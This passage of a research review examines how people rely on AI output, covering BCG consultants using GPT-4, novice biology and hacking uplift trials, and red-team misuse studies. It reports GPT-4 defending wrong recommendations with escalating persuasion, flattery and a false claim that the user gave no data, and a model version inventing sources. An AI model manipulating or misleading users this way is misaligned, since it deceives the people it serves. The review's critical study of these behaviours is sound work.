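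Because the frontier is jagged, models can fail on tasks that people find easy, so neither experts nor novices can rely on a task's difficulty to know when to be careful. Experts may still recognise a wrong answer when they see one, but knowing a subject well doesn't let them predict which questions the model will get wrong.

### GPT-4 at a consulting firm

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts about 1% of applicants. Each consultant first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on prompt engineering.

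The consultants had good reason to try hard. BCG gave everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5% of performers, recognition that counts towards annual bonuses. It also told supervisors about the top 20%.

About half of the consultants (385) worked on a task that GPT-4 could do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, which involved work such as segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Business students scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview.

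### A case built to make GPT-4 fail

The other 373 consultants worked on a case that the researchers had designed to defeat GPT-4. They started from the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews, then tested and revised it until consultants could solve it but GPT-4 could not do so without a lot of human guidance. The case worked as follows:

1. The consultant received a spreadsheet of financial data about a company's brands, along with notes from interviews with people at the company.
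2. They had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth and suggest ways to improve it.
3. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed how they should read the numbers.
4. If the consultant simply gave GPT-4 the instructions, the data and the interviews, it would recommend the wrong brand.

The consultants were familiar with the format because they had just solved, without AI, a similar case about sales channels. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

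| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% (109 of 129) | 70.6% (84 of 119) | 60.0% (75 of 125) |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. Most consultants in the group without GPT-4 solved the case, so consultants evidently had the skill to do it. Some of those with GPT-4 must have accepted a wrong answer that they would have avoided on their own.

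Consultants who received the prompting overview were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They also finished about five minutes sooner. Learning to write better prompts may have made them more confident in the tool without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

The calculation used for the film experiments gives a rough estimate of f, the rate at which people accept wrong output. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, f was about 16% with GPT-4 alone and 29% with the overview. The true rates were higher if GPT-4 sometimes gave the right answer, as it may have for consultants who guided it well. Even so, most consultants who could have solved the case alone seem to have rejected the wrong answer. In the film experiments, where people had little relevant knowledge, f was about two-thirds.

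The consultants would also have been right more often than novices without AI, so wrong recommendations could lower their accuracy more. A novice who would have picked the right brand 20% of the time could accept every wrong recommendation and lose only 20 percentage points, about as much as the consultants lost.

### Better writing, worse answers

GPT-4 made the recommendations more persuasive even when they were wrong. Other BCG consultants and business students rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and those using GPT-4 scored roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points higher after adjusting for differences between the consultants.

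A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would therefore have scored about 7, compared with an average of 6.0 for correct recommendations written without AI. The figure for wrong answers without AI comes from only 20 people, so the exact difference is uncertain. But a manager judging these recommendations by the quality of the argument would have had little chance of spotting the wrong ones.

### Did GPT-4 help weaker consultants more?

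On the shoe task, weaker consultants seem to have gained more from GPT-4 than stronger ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that performance improved by 43% for below-average consultants and 17% for above-average consultants. People often cite these figures as evidence that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers.

The researchers split the consultants who used GPT-4 into halves by their scores on the first task, which they did without AI, and compared those scores with their scores on the shoe task. Some people in the bottom half would have scored better the next time even without AI, which weakens the comparison. Yu and colleagues found the same problem among radiologists.

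Scores on the first task were also weak predictors of scores on the second. Across all 385 consultants, a score one point higher on the first task went with a score only 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, after adjusting for whether they had AI. If the link was just as weak among consultants without AI, most of the gap between the weaker and stronger halves would have disappeared even if nobody had used it. AI may have weakened the link, since two-thirds of the sample used it. A fairer test would compare consultants who had GPT-4 with equally skilled ones who did not, separately in each half.

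We can learn even less from the brand case about who was easiest to mislead, because the main analysis doesn't report GPT-4's effect separately for weaker and stronger consultants. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, but this figure combines people with and without AI. The newer consultants could have been more willing to accept GPT-4's answer, or just worse at the case. The researchers have the data to help settle this by comparing GPT-4's effect on newer and longer-serving consultants.

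Even that comparison would be weak evidence about novices. All the participants were trained professionals working in their own field, and the weaker half would count as highly skilled almost anywhere else. The experiment is good evidence that professionals sometimes overrely on AI, at least early in their careers, but it didn't test whether people without business training would have done so more.

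In experiments on other kinds of work, results differ on whom AI helps most. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes one in which the weakest law students did much better on exams with AI, while the strongest did worse. In another experiment, with small business owners in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI advice, but weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it. Like the people who consulted medical chatbots, the weaker owners may not have known what to ask or which suggestions to follow.

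Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) find a similar divide in their review, *AI and jobs*. Less experienced workers tend to gain more from language models on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. They warn that some of the gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", in which workers submit the AI's output unchanged. These workers accept the AI's errors too, but their work will look much better as long as the model is good at the task. More than 70% of the experiments reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so this research may make deference look safer than it is.

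### When consultants challenged the answer

In Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, researchers describe how 72 of the consultants tried to check GPT-4's recommendation on the brand case by asking for clarification or justification, or by pointing out problems. GPT-4 generally defended its answer, and did so more strongly the more they objected.

The model first added statistics and other information to support the original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. After further objections, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

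The 72 consultants who challenged the answer may have been a minority. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study had 244 consultants, the same number that had GPT-4 for the brand case. Walsh reports 4,339 prompts in total, which averages about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, and 60 seems too many for a task that took around half an hour. If nobody else challenged the answer, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never did.

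The researchers conclude that checking an answer with the model that produced it can make people more likely to accept a mistake. This is plausible, but Walsh gives no figures for how many of the 72 chose the wrong brand, or how they compared with consultants who asked no questions. Arguing with GPT-4 may have persuaded some of them and made others suspicious.

The conversations show that GPT-4's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. A consultant could check the interview notes and find the detail GPT-4 had mishandled, but a novice who didn't know what to look for might have had no better option than to ask GPT-4 again.

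### Working outside one's own field

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG, a large UK firm, that comes closer to comparing novices with experts. The researchers gave employees a task from one occupation at the firm and randomly assigned them to work with or without a generative AI tool built for the firm. Some participants worked in that occupation ("insiders"), some in a related one ("adjacent outsiders") and some in a much less related one ("distant outsiders").

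According to Fortune (2026), the participants first planned an article by setting out its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. AI almost eliminated the gap between insiders and outsiders in the planning. It reduced the gap less in the writing, especially for distant outsiders. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI can no longer meaningfully reduce the gap a "GenAI wall".

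The distant outsiders were professionals, but they count as novices at this task because they had no training in it. Their results suggest that AI can give novices a good plan without enabling them to carry it out as well as an expert. Some biology researchers similarly separate knowledge-based uplift from uplift at the bench.

Overreliance is one possible explanation for the wall. Distant outsiders may have kept passages that an insider would have recognised as wrong or unsuitable. But copying alone can't explain why they benefited less than adjacent outsiders. If everyone had submitted the tool's first draft, the groups would have produced similar articles unless their requests differed. The distant outsiders may have written worse requests, or spoiled good drafts by editing them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured the quality of the work, not how often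 people accepted wrong suggestions.

### Can people learn where the frontier lies?

Overreliance would matter less if users soon learned which tasks not to give a model. Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to errors on easy and hard tasks. They recruited 577 adults in the United States and showed each one ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

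Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. The middle column of the table gives the value of an attempt if the tool kept succeeding at the rate the participant had seen.

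| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of an attempt | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| Three | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| Five | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People relied less on the tool after seeing more failures, but they adjusted much less than the failure rates alone would justify. The value of an attempt fell by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. People who saw the most reliable version bid far below its apparent value, which looks like underreliance but may have been sensible. They had to write their own prompts, which could have been worse than the ones they had seen, and some people dislike risking money even at good odds.

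Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Exploratory results suggest that failures on easy diagrams did put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only if they saw five failures.

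We can't tell from the average bid whether participants learned where the tool was reliable. Suppose one person learns perfectly that the tool fails on easy diagrams, and another that it fails on hard ones. The first should bid little for easy diagrams and a lot for hard ones, and the second should do the opposite. The new diagrams included two easy ones, two hard ones and four in between, so both people could have the same average bid, and so could someone who had learned nothing. A better test would be whether each person bid less for the type of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail.

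The diagrams were probably an easy case for learning, too. Anyone can see how complex a diagram is, and the participants found out immediately whether each attempt had worked. The BCG case had no visible sign that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and nobody told the consultants that it had. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with strange abilities as long as they can predict it. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else, but people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect.

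Gans (2026) uses a mathematical model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* to explain why this kind of knowledge may take a long time to acquire with language models. He compares a language model's abilities to a bridge resting on pylons. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly, and the planks between them sag more as the gaps get longer. Suppose half of the gaps are two metres long and half are eight. The average gap is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance over short gaps and 80% over long ones, so the average gap under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, users may run into a language model's weak spots more often than its average ability would suggest.

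A user who could see the pylons would cross only the short gaps. Real users have to find them by trial and error. Gans shows that this can be slow when there are many kinds of question and reliability changes sharply between similar ones. His model assumes that people learn something about reliability each time they use the AI. Domain experts can do this more easily because they can often tell whether an answer was right. Novices may need someone else to tell them, so they could use a model for months and learn little about where it fails. No experiment described here has tested this difference directly.

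### How far the frontier has moved

The consultants used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Newer models had overtaken the experts within about a year. A current model might well solve the brand case from a simple prompt, so the 19-point fall is a result about GPT-4 in 2023, not an estimate of how much AI harms consultants today. It also comes from a single case that the researchers had designed to make the model fail.

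Better models don't necessarily have a smoother frontier. In Gans's example, doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to one and four metres, but someone crossing the bridge still spends 80% of the distance over the longer ones. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found an uneven frontier in a newer kind of system that could chat, edit shared work and generate images. They assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI agent wrote better text, but teams of two people produced better images.

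People who delegated more of the work to the agent tended to produce better text but not better images. Ju and Aral did not randomly assign how much people delegated, so this doesn't prove that delegating improved the text. It does suggest that delegating could improve one part of an advertisement without improving another. The participants came from the general public, and the experiment did not compare them with advertising professionals, who might have been better at deciding which parts to do themselves.

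## Biology trials with novice participants

The consultants were highly trained, but worries about misuse are mainly about people with no relevant training. Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much AI helps such people with biology. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and coding problems to work on at a computer, and Hong and colleagues gave them practical tasks in a laboratory. AI helped a great deal at the computer but much less in the laboratory.

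Neither trial gave AI to domain experts, so the trials can't show whether novices accept more wrong output than experts do. They provide some evidence about how novices use AI on long, difficult tasks and whether novices notice its mistakes.

### Questions and coding problems

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people in two groups. Ten people, mostly from subjects outside science and engineering, worked through six sets of written questions over two months, with AI on some questions and only the internet on others. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, with access to AI randomly assigned.

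Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. They also had generous time limits, from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. They say AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer with AI to the odds without it.

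The table gives the unadjusted scores. A dash marks a score that the paper's text doesn't state.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
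| LAB-Bench (research skills) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench (one of three coding tasks) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology (coding) | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The scores on the first three sets are low partly because an answer counted only if it included every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Because the experts didn't use AI, the comparison can't show whether they would catch more of its mistakes than the novices would.

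On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices also outscored the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. If so, the novices contributed something of their own, since copying one model's answers would not have beaten the best model's score. But the evidence is thin. The set had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% corresponds to five right answers. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found the questions online.

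Long-Form Virology was the only set where AI didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the paper the task was based on, so participants without AI already had the most important source.

### Signs of reliance

Participants wrote notes about each task, and a language model labelled the behaviour they described without being given their group assignments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants with AI deferred to it heavily but not completely.

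| Behaviour mentioned at least once | Share of those with AI |
|---|---|
| Used a model for research | 93.5% |
| Checked a model's output | 83.1% |
| Asked a model for a direct answer | 80.5% |
| Was unsure which model to believe | 51.9% |

The 83.1% figure is the most encouraging because it suggests that novices don't simply copy a model's output. But someone who looked up one minor fact in two months would count the same as someone who checked everything. The figure also doesn't measure how many checks uncovered a mistake.

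It is also unclear who the percentages describe. No group of 57 or fewer people can produce 83.1%, but 64 out of 77 can, and the other three figures also fit a total of 77. The researchers may have counted the same person several times, once for each task set. If so, the ten people who answered the written questions could account for most of the total.

The notes include examples of both careful and uncritical use. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about an answer and did outside research to settle it. Another didn't feel stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers. Agreement seems to have reassured participants in the used-car experiment too.

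Two other notes come from a coding task on which nobody in either group scored any points. Only the participant without AI seemed to know that it was going badly. That participant described their own methods as "completely ineffective", while the participant with AI wrote, "I didn't particularly feel stuck at any point."

These are just two people, but the confidence ratings show a similar pattern. Participants with AI were more confident than those without it at every stage of every task set, including Long-Form Virology, where they scored no better.

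### Confidence and accuracy

Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it about 35%. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the AI group as better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

People can be better calibrated without being able to tell which answers are wrong. A novice who copies every answer from a model that is right 45% of the time, and always reports 45% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to reject. In this study, calibration may have improved just because the AI made confident answers more accurate.

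The AI group may even have made more confident mistakes overall, because they were highly confident much more often. If, hypothetically, people with AI were certain of 60 answers out of 100 and people without it were certain of 20, these scores would imply about 33 confident mistakes with AI and 13 without it. The AI group's actual confidence ratings clustered between 90 and 100, while the other group's were more spread out.

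Zhang and colleagues also report that people with AI corrected more major errors, and suggest that this may explain much of their improvement. They estimate that AI increased the share of responses describing such a correction by 37 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 6 to 67 points. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their simpler count, in which only 16.9% of people with AI and 10.3% of people without it ever described one.

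The label also doesn't record whether the error was the participant's or the model's. A participant who uses a model to find a mistake in their own reasoning has benefited from accepting correct output. Evidence that novices can resist bad advice would have to come from cases where participants found a mistake in the model's reasoning and rejected it.

### Does more deference lead to better scores?

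Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits their suggestion that novices relied on the models too little. They don't report how strong the relationship was. Their list of labelled behaviours doesn't include deference, so it is unclear how they measured it.

The relationship is also observational, because the researchers didn't randomly assign some people to defer more. A participant who writes clear questions may get better answers, find fewer reasons to reject them, and score higher. People may also have deferred more on the task sets where the models did best. In either case, good output would have caused the deference, and deferring more on other questions might not have helped.

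Still, deferring to the models probably raised scores here, because the models were far more accurate than the participants. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices without AI were right only 5.1% of the time, so those with AI probably had very few correct answers of their own to replace with the models' wrong ones.

This result gives little evidence about whether novices recognise wrong output, and it also depends on how the tests treat mistakes. A wrong answer on a written test is penalised no more than a blank one, but following a wrong instruction in a laboratory can waste days of work.

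The novices scored well below the models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, so copying the models' answers might have raised their scores. But like the members of the public who consulted medical chatbots, the novices may not have been given some of the correct answers. They may have left information out of their prompts or used a weaker model than the one that achieved the published score.

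Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better than refusals, because people recognise a refusal but may waste time on a false lead. This approach relies on novices accepting the wrong answers. The researchers report no experiment comparing the two, and their own participants could check one model's answer against another's. Deliberately wrong answers could also mislead students and scientists who asked for legitimate reasons.

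### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

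Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. They could try as many times as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was success on three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Some figures below are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task completed | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
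|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. This is too few to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

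To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task without AI, about 28% could complete it with AI, though anything from 15% to 52% would be consistent with the data. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

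AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which the AI group completed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. These results aren't independent, since anyone who reached a late step must have passed the earlier ones, but they suggest that AI helped people get started even when it didn't help them finish.

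### Quick requests for the wrong materials

The AI group fell behind only on the last step of the DNA task, which also provides the best evidence of undetected errors. Participants had to work out what materials they needed and request them. Those with AI made their first request sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials.

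The most natural explanation is that novices accepted some of these answers without realising they were wrong. But participants could try repeatedly, so some may have doubted an answer and sent the request anyway to see whether it worked. People without AI also requested wrong materials, so the AI group may have lost only an early advantage over them.

The later steps are also suggestive. In the AI group, 22 people produced at least one piece of DNA that was correct or nearly correct, compared with 18 in the other group. But completing the task required two perfect pieces, and only 12 of the 22 managed this, compared with 14 of the 18.

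We would expect this pattern if people with AI overlooked small mistakes, or if the AI helped weaker participants reach a stage they couldn't have reached alone, where they then got stuck. With so few people, it could also be chance.

### Losing faith in the AI

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the limitations of the AI rather than to the difficulty of the work.

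This seems to count against the idea that novices can't tell when AI output is wrong. In the film experiments, people stayed confident in answers that were nearly always wrong, but nobody told them the right answers. In a laboratory, a mistake eventually shows up as dead cells or a failed test.

Such results come late, however, and they don't identify the cause. A novice whose cells die may have followed a bad instruction from the AI or carried out a good one badly. After repeated failures, the novice could come to trust all the AI's output a little less, including its correct advice, without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

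The opposite trend in the group without AI also calls for some caution, because these participants could imagine an assistant that solved all their problems and never had the chance to be disappointed by it.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how a technique should look, which is hard to convey in text. So the effect of AI may have been small because novices received correct advice and trusted it, but lacked the practical skill to carry it out.

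### Prior experience

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of AI varied with participants' biology experience and found no significant difference. They tested this only for the cell task, because too few participants had completed most of the others.

Their best estimate is that AI's effect on the odds of success was about a third smaller for each additional standard deviation of experience. But the margin of error runs from 66% smaller to 36% larger, so AI could have helped more experienced participants much less or somewhat more.

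The test could not show much about expertise in any case, because the researchers had admitted only novices. The average participant scored below five on a 30-point experience scale, so the test compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more.

Participants with better general reasoning ability were more likely to succeed, and the odds of completing the cell task almost doubled with each standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning. There was no sign that AI helped good reasoners more or less than others, although this estimate was also very imprecise. Some participants hardly used the models while others exchanged a huge amount of text with them, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to complete the cell task.

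### An untested explanation

Hong and colleagues argue that trouble recognising wrong answers may explain why novices in their trial benefited only a little from AI, and why trained researchers have had more success with AI systems.

The quick but often wrong requests in the DNA task fit this explanation. But the trial didn't test it, because the researchers didn't report how often participants accepted correct and wrong suggestions, and no group of trained biologists used AI. The successes with trained researchers come from other studies with different tasks and AI systems, so expertise may not explain the difference in results.

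Another explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that their participants didn't know how to use the models well. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. If novices accept too many wrong answers, they need better ways to check them, but if they never obtain the right answers, they need better prompts or a model that asks better questions.

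The researchers may already have the data to make progress on this. They recorded the participants' conversations with the models and the outcome of each task. Experts could judge whether each piece of advice was correct and check whether the participant followed it. This would give rough acceptance rates for correct and wrong output, at least for decisions that leave a clear record, such as requests for materials.

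Newer models could change the results even if novices are no better at spotting errors, because a novice who accepts all of a model's output does better as the model improves. The participants mostly used models released by mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues note that more recent biology systems make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences.

### A pilot study and the UK's tests

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, points in the same direction. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group.

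A difference of two people could easily be chance, and the results are harder to interpret because staff helped participants who got stuck. The study also reports that four people with AI and three without had succeeded after a second attempt, but its separate counts for the group without AI, one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, add up to two.

The study doesn't report how often participants accepted or rejected wrong advice, but it does describe one kind of error. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Even a novice can reject that instruction because they can see the button isn't there, whereas a wrong DNA sequence looks just like a correct one to someone who can't read it. How well novices reject wrong output may therefore depend on whether they can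 see the mistake for themselves, much as it did for the specialists who checked false alarms on brain scans.

The researchers at Los Alamos argue that future trials should focus on how AI helps people rather than on whether a difference is statistically significant. They recommend measuring success at each stage and, where possible, recording what participants ask the AI. These records would make it easier to find where a novice accepted a bad instruction.

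The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests AI systems for risks in biology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models, working alone, now score up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on the institute's open-ended questions and are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Even these models make many errors that users would need to catch. The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model that does 60% better would score about 61%. The institute also found that models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order, a problem similar to the one Hong's participants had.

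The UK AI Security Institute also studies how using a model affects people's success in the laboratory, and it aims to publish more of those results. Overall success rates would help measure uplift. To show whether novices overrely on AI, the results would also need to include how often participants and trained biologists followed wrong advice on the same tasks.

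## Misuse trials that include more skilled participants

Both large biology trials gave AI only to novices. Other misuse trials have included people with relevant training, so they might show whether experts gain more from a model or catch more of its mistakes. Biologists with PhDs seemed to gain more than students from GPT-4, but novice hackers seemed to gain more than technically trained ones from newer chatbots. The tasks, the models and the participants' starting levels all differed, which could explain both results even if experts and novices relied on AI in the same way.

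### PhD biologists and students

The best-known comparison is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants answered five research questions about creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used GPT-4.

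| | PhD biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Gain in completeness with GPT-4 | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that answered risky questions | Standard version |
| Conversations that included a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |

The biologists' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but none of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could detect only very large effects.

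The two groups also used different models. OpenAI gave the biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests, partly because few of them used chatbots regularly and they would not have known how to get around refusals. About half of the students used chatbots every day, but they had the standard version and spent a lot of time trying to get past its safeguards.

Refusals alone probably don't explain the difference in gains. If the students would otherwise have gained 0.88 points, and each refusal removed all the benefit of a conversation, refusals in 10% of conversations would still have left them with a gain of about 0.79. The effect of refusals could be larger, since students may have asked vaguer questions to avoid them. It could also be smaller, because a second count, in which GPT-4 classified the responses, found refusals or errors in 28 of the students' responses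 and 17 of the biologists'.

The research version also differed in other ways. In one example it listed 18 items where the standard version listed ten, and it was more likely to cite sources, some of which it had made up. Longer answers could have raised the biologists' scores without any special skill, but the invented sources gave them more wrong output to reject.

The scoring may also have favoured the biologists. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. A student who got the basics wrong therefore got no credit for correct advanced details from GPT-4, although GPT-4 could also have supplied the basics.

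OpenAI looked at ten responses from each group and noticed that the biologists asked the model more detailed questions. This advantage of expertise improves the answers people receive, but not their ability to tell which are wrong. Some people in both groups relied entirely on the model and visited no websites, while others never used it. Either choice could have been sensible, depending on whether the model was right.

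OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, mainly because the students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had intended. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it.

RAND had found even less in a red-team study, in which teams act as attackers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a summer 2023 language model. The difference in how workable the plans were could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64). Each score rated a team's whole plan, so the scores can't show whether a trained member caught an error that an untrained one would have accepted.

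### Novice and technical hackers

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on hacking, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people in different skill tiers attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

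On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, AI made novices 2.2 times faster and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues call the results limited evidence that novices gain more.

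A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. If, say, 90% of technical participants could finish the easiest chain without help, AI could raise their completion rate by at most 10 percentage points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so results from those chains can't show who benefits more.

The speed comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker, slower novices to finish, they would count towards the average with AI but not the one without it. The true speed gain for a given novice could then be larger than 2.2 times.

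Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Correct advice about the first step adds little for technical participants, who already know how to begin. A novice can benefit from it just by accepting it, even if they can't recognise bad advice.

Refusals affected this trial too. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) had to follow up three or more times. If one tier got more refusals than the other, their gains would differ for a reason unrelated to how well people judge output.

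The technical participants weren't domain experts either. RAND studied attackers below the level of professional cyber researchers, and only some of the technical group had a background in security. A specialist might have noticed errors that both groups missed.

Hacking exercises may also be easier for novices than biology because a bad command usually fails straight away, while a person planning a laboratory procedure on paper gets no such warning. But a failed command, like a dish of dead cells, often doesn't show what went wrong. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a small experiment with earlier models in which AI helped novice hackers produce working code faster but left them poorly equipped to check for false or misleading output.

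### The same narrowing in a hacking competition

A much larger set of results also shows a smaller benefit from AI among top teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. It counts 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

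These figures seem to show that AI helps skilled people less, but teams registered either with AI agents or without them, so the people who brought agents may have been better hackers to begin with, or more committed to the competition. Skill was also measured by how well a team did in the competition itself, so the ranking already reflects any help from AI.

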